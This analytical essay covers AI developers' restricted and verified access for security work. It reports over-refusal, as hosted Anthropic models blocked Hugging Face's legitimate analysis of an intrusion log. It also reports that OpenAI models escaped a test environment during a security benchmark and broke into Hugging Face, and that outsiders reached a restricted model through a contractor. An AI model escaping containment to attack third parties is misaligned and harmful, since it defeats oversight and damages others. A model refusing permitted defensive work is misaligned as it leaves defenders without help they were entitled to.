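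Even if developers approve only the right people, others may get in through those people's accounts. In April 2026 a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that preceded Mythos 5. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from an earlier leak to guess the model's location, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model's restricted release, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had affected its core systems, and the group reportedly hadn't used the model for attacks.

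Checking customers more carefully wouldn't have prevented this, because the group never applied as customers. The current rules do address stolen access. Defense Access requires a second login factor and new API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will require login methods that resist phishing and will no longer allow long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require background checks and devices under the organisation's control. These measures limit how long a thief can use a stolen key, but organisations mostly attest to their own compliance, and seven days could still be long enough for a serious intrusion.

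Verification also can't establish that a particular job is authorised. A Red Team applicant with its own testing team confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic doesn't see that approval when a request arrives, so it can't easily tell when a verified tester goes beyond the agreed targets.

### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. To find out what the agent had done, the company first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events using leading models available only through their developers' services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the requests contained large amounts of real attack material. The company then ran GLM-5.2,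 an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers and within hours finished an analysis that would usually take days.

Hugging Face's first statement didn't name the models that had failed. A later report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which had "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

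Log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart are all on Anthropic's benign list, so by Anthropic's own categories most of these blocks were probably mistakes. A likely cause is that Anthropic's Fable classifiers check everything the model reads, including files. That helps them catch a request whose harmful part lies in earlier text, such as "tell me more about the third". But when a defender submits the record of an attack, the attacker's words may trigger them too.

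Verification might have helped, since Defense Access now covers this kind of work. But Anthropic aims to decide applications within two days, which is too slow for a company that discovers an intrusion and needs to understand it within hours. A security team would have to apply in advance, and Anthropic warns that even approved users may find permitted work blocked.

Hugging Face advised having a capable model tested and ready to run before an incident. Unlike verified access to a hosted model, this lets a company keep the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. But it requires expensive hardware and people who can run it, which many victims of attacks don't have, though Hugging Face did.

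### How developers answer the charge of over-refusal

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, saying defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in arguing this, but the blocked investigation supports his point. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would perform.

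Anthropic's published rules are partly consistent with Sacks's view. They class finding a flaw as low-risk if other models can find it, and Anthropic says it is beneficial for Fable to find and fix such flaws. Sacks and Anthropic therefore disagree less about the principle than about classifiers that block far more than it requires. Sacks's argument doesn't cover tasks that only the most capable American models can do, the tasks Anthropic most wants to restrict.

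Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards block legitimate work. When it brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier that flagged even more harmless requests, it said it had known that false positives would frustrate users but had accepted them to make the model's other abilities widely available. On its help page for the Fable models, Anthropic calls the safeguards "intentionally broad", promises to make them more precise and suggests that affected defenders apply for verification. OpenAI also offers verified access, and tells approved users to contact support if it still blocks a clearly defensive request.

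These are reasonable answers for most users, who lose little when a model occasionally declines a security question. They are less satisfactory for defenders, who have to apply for access or complain when the developer's classifier makes a mistake, and may not have time for either during an attack.

### Open-weight models

Verification controls access only to models that a developer hosts. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without an identity check, and the open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested hardly ever refused. If an open-weight model does a task well, safeguards on hosted models mostly inconvenience people who follow the rules.

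Another gap is that checks on customers can't prevent an attack by a model that its developer is running in-house. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test environment while trying to solve a security benchmark, as Forlini reports. Hugging Face initially suspected that the attacker had used a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one.

The developers mostly defend restricted access as a way to gain time. Anthropic says its early releases to selected partners gave defenders a chance to fix flaws before models with similar abilities became widely available. Google DeepMind (2026) gave the same reason in July for limiting an earlier security model to governments and trusted partners. This argument holds only while open-weight models remain less capable than the restricted ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, came out in mid-June, and Forlini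 cites a report that it matched Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If so, by July developers kept little from a determined attacker by refusing security work at that level, but restricting Mythos-level abilities could still gain time.

The value of that time depends on whether maintainers of important software can use it. Volunteers maintain many widely used open-source programs and may not have the money or staff to search them for flaws. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure such projects.
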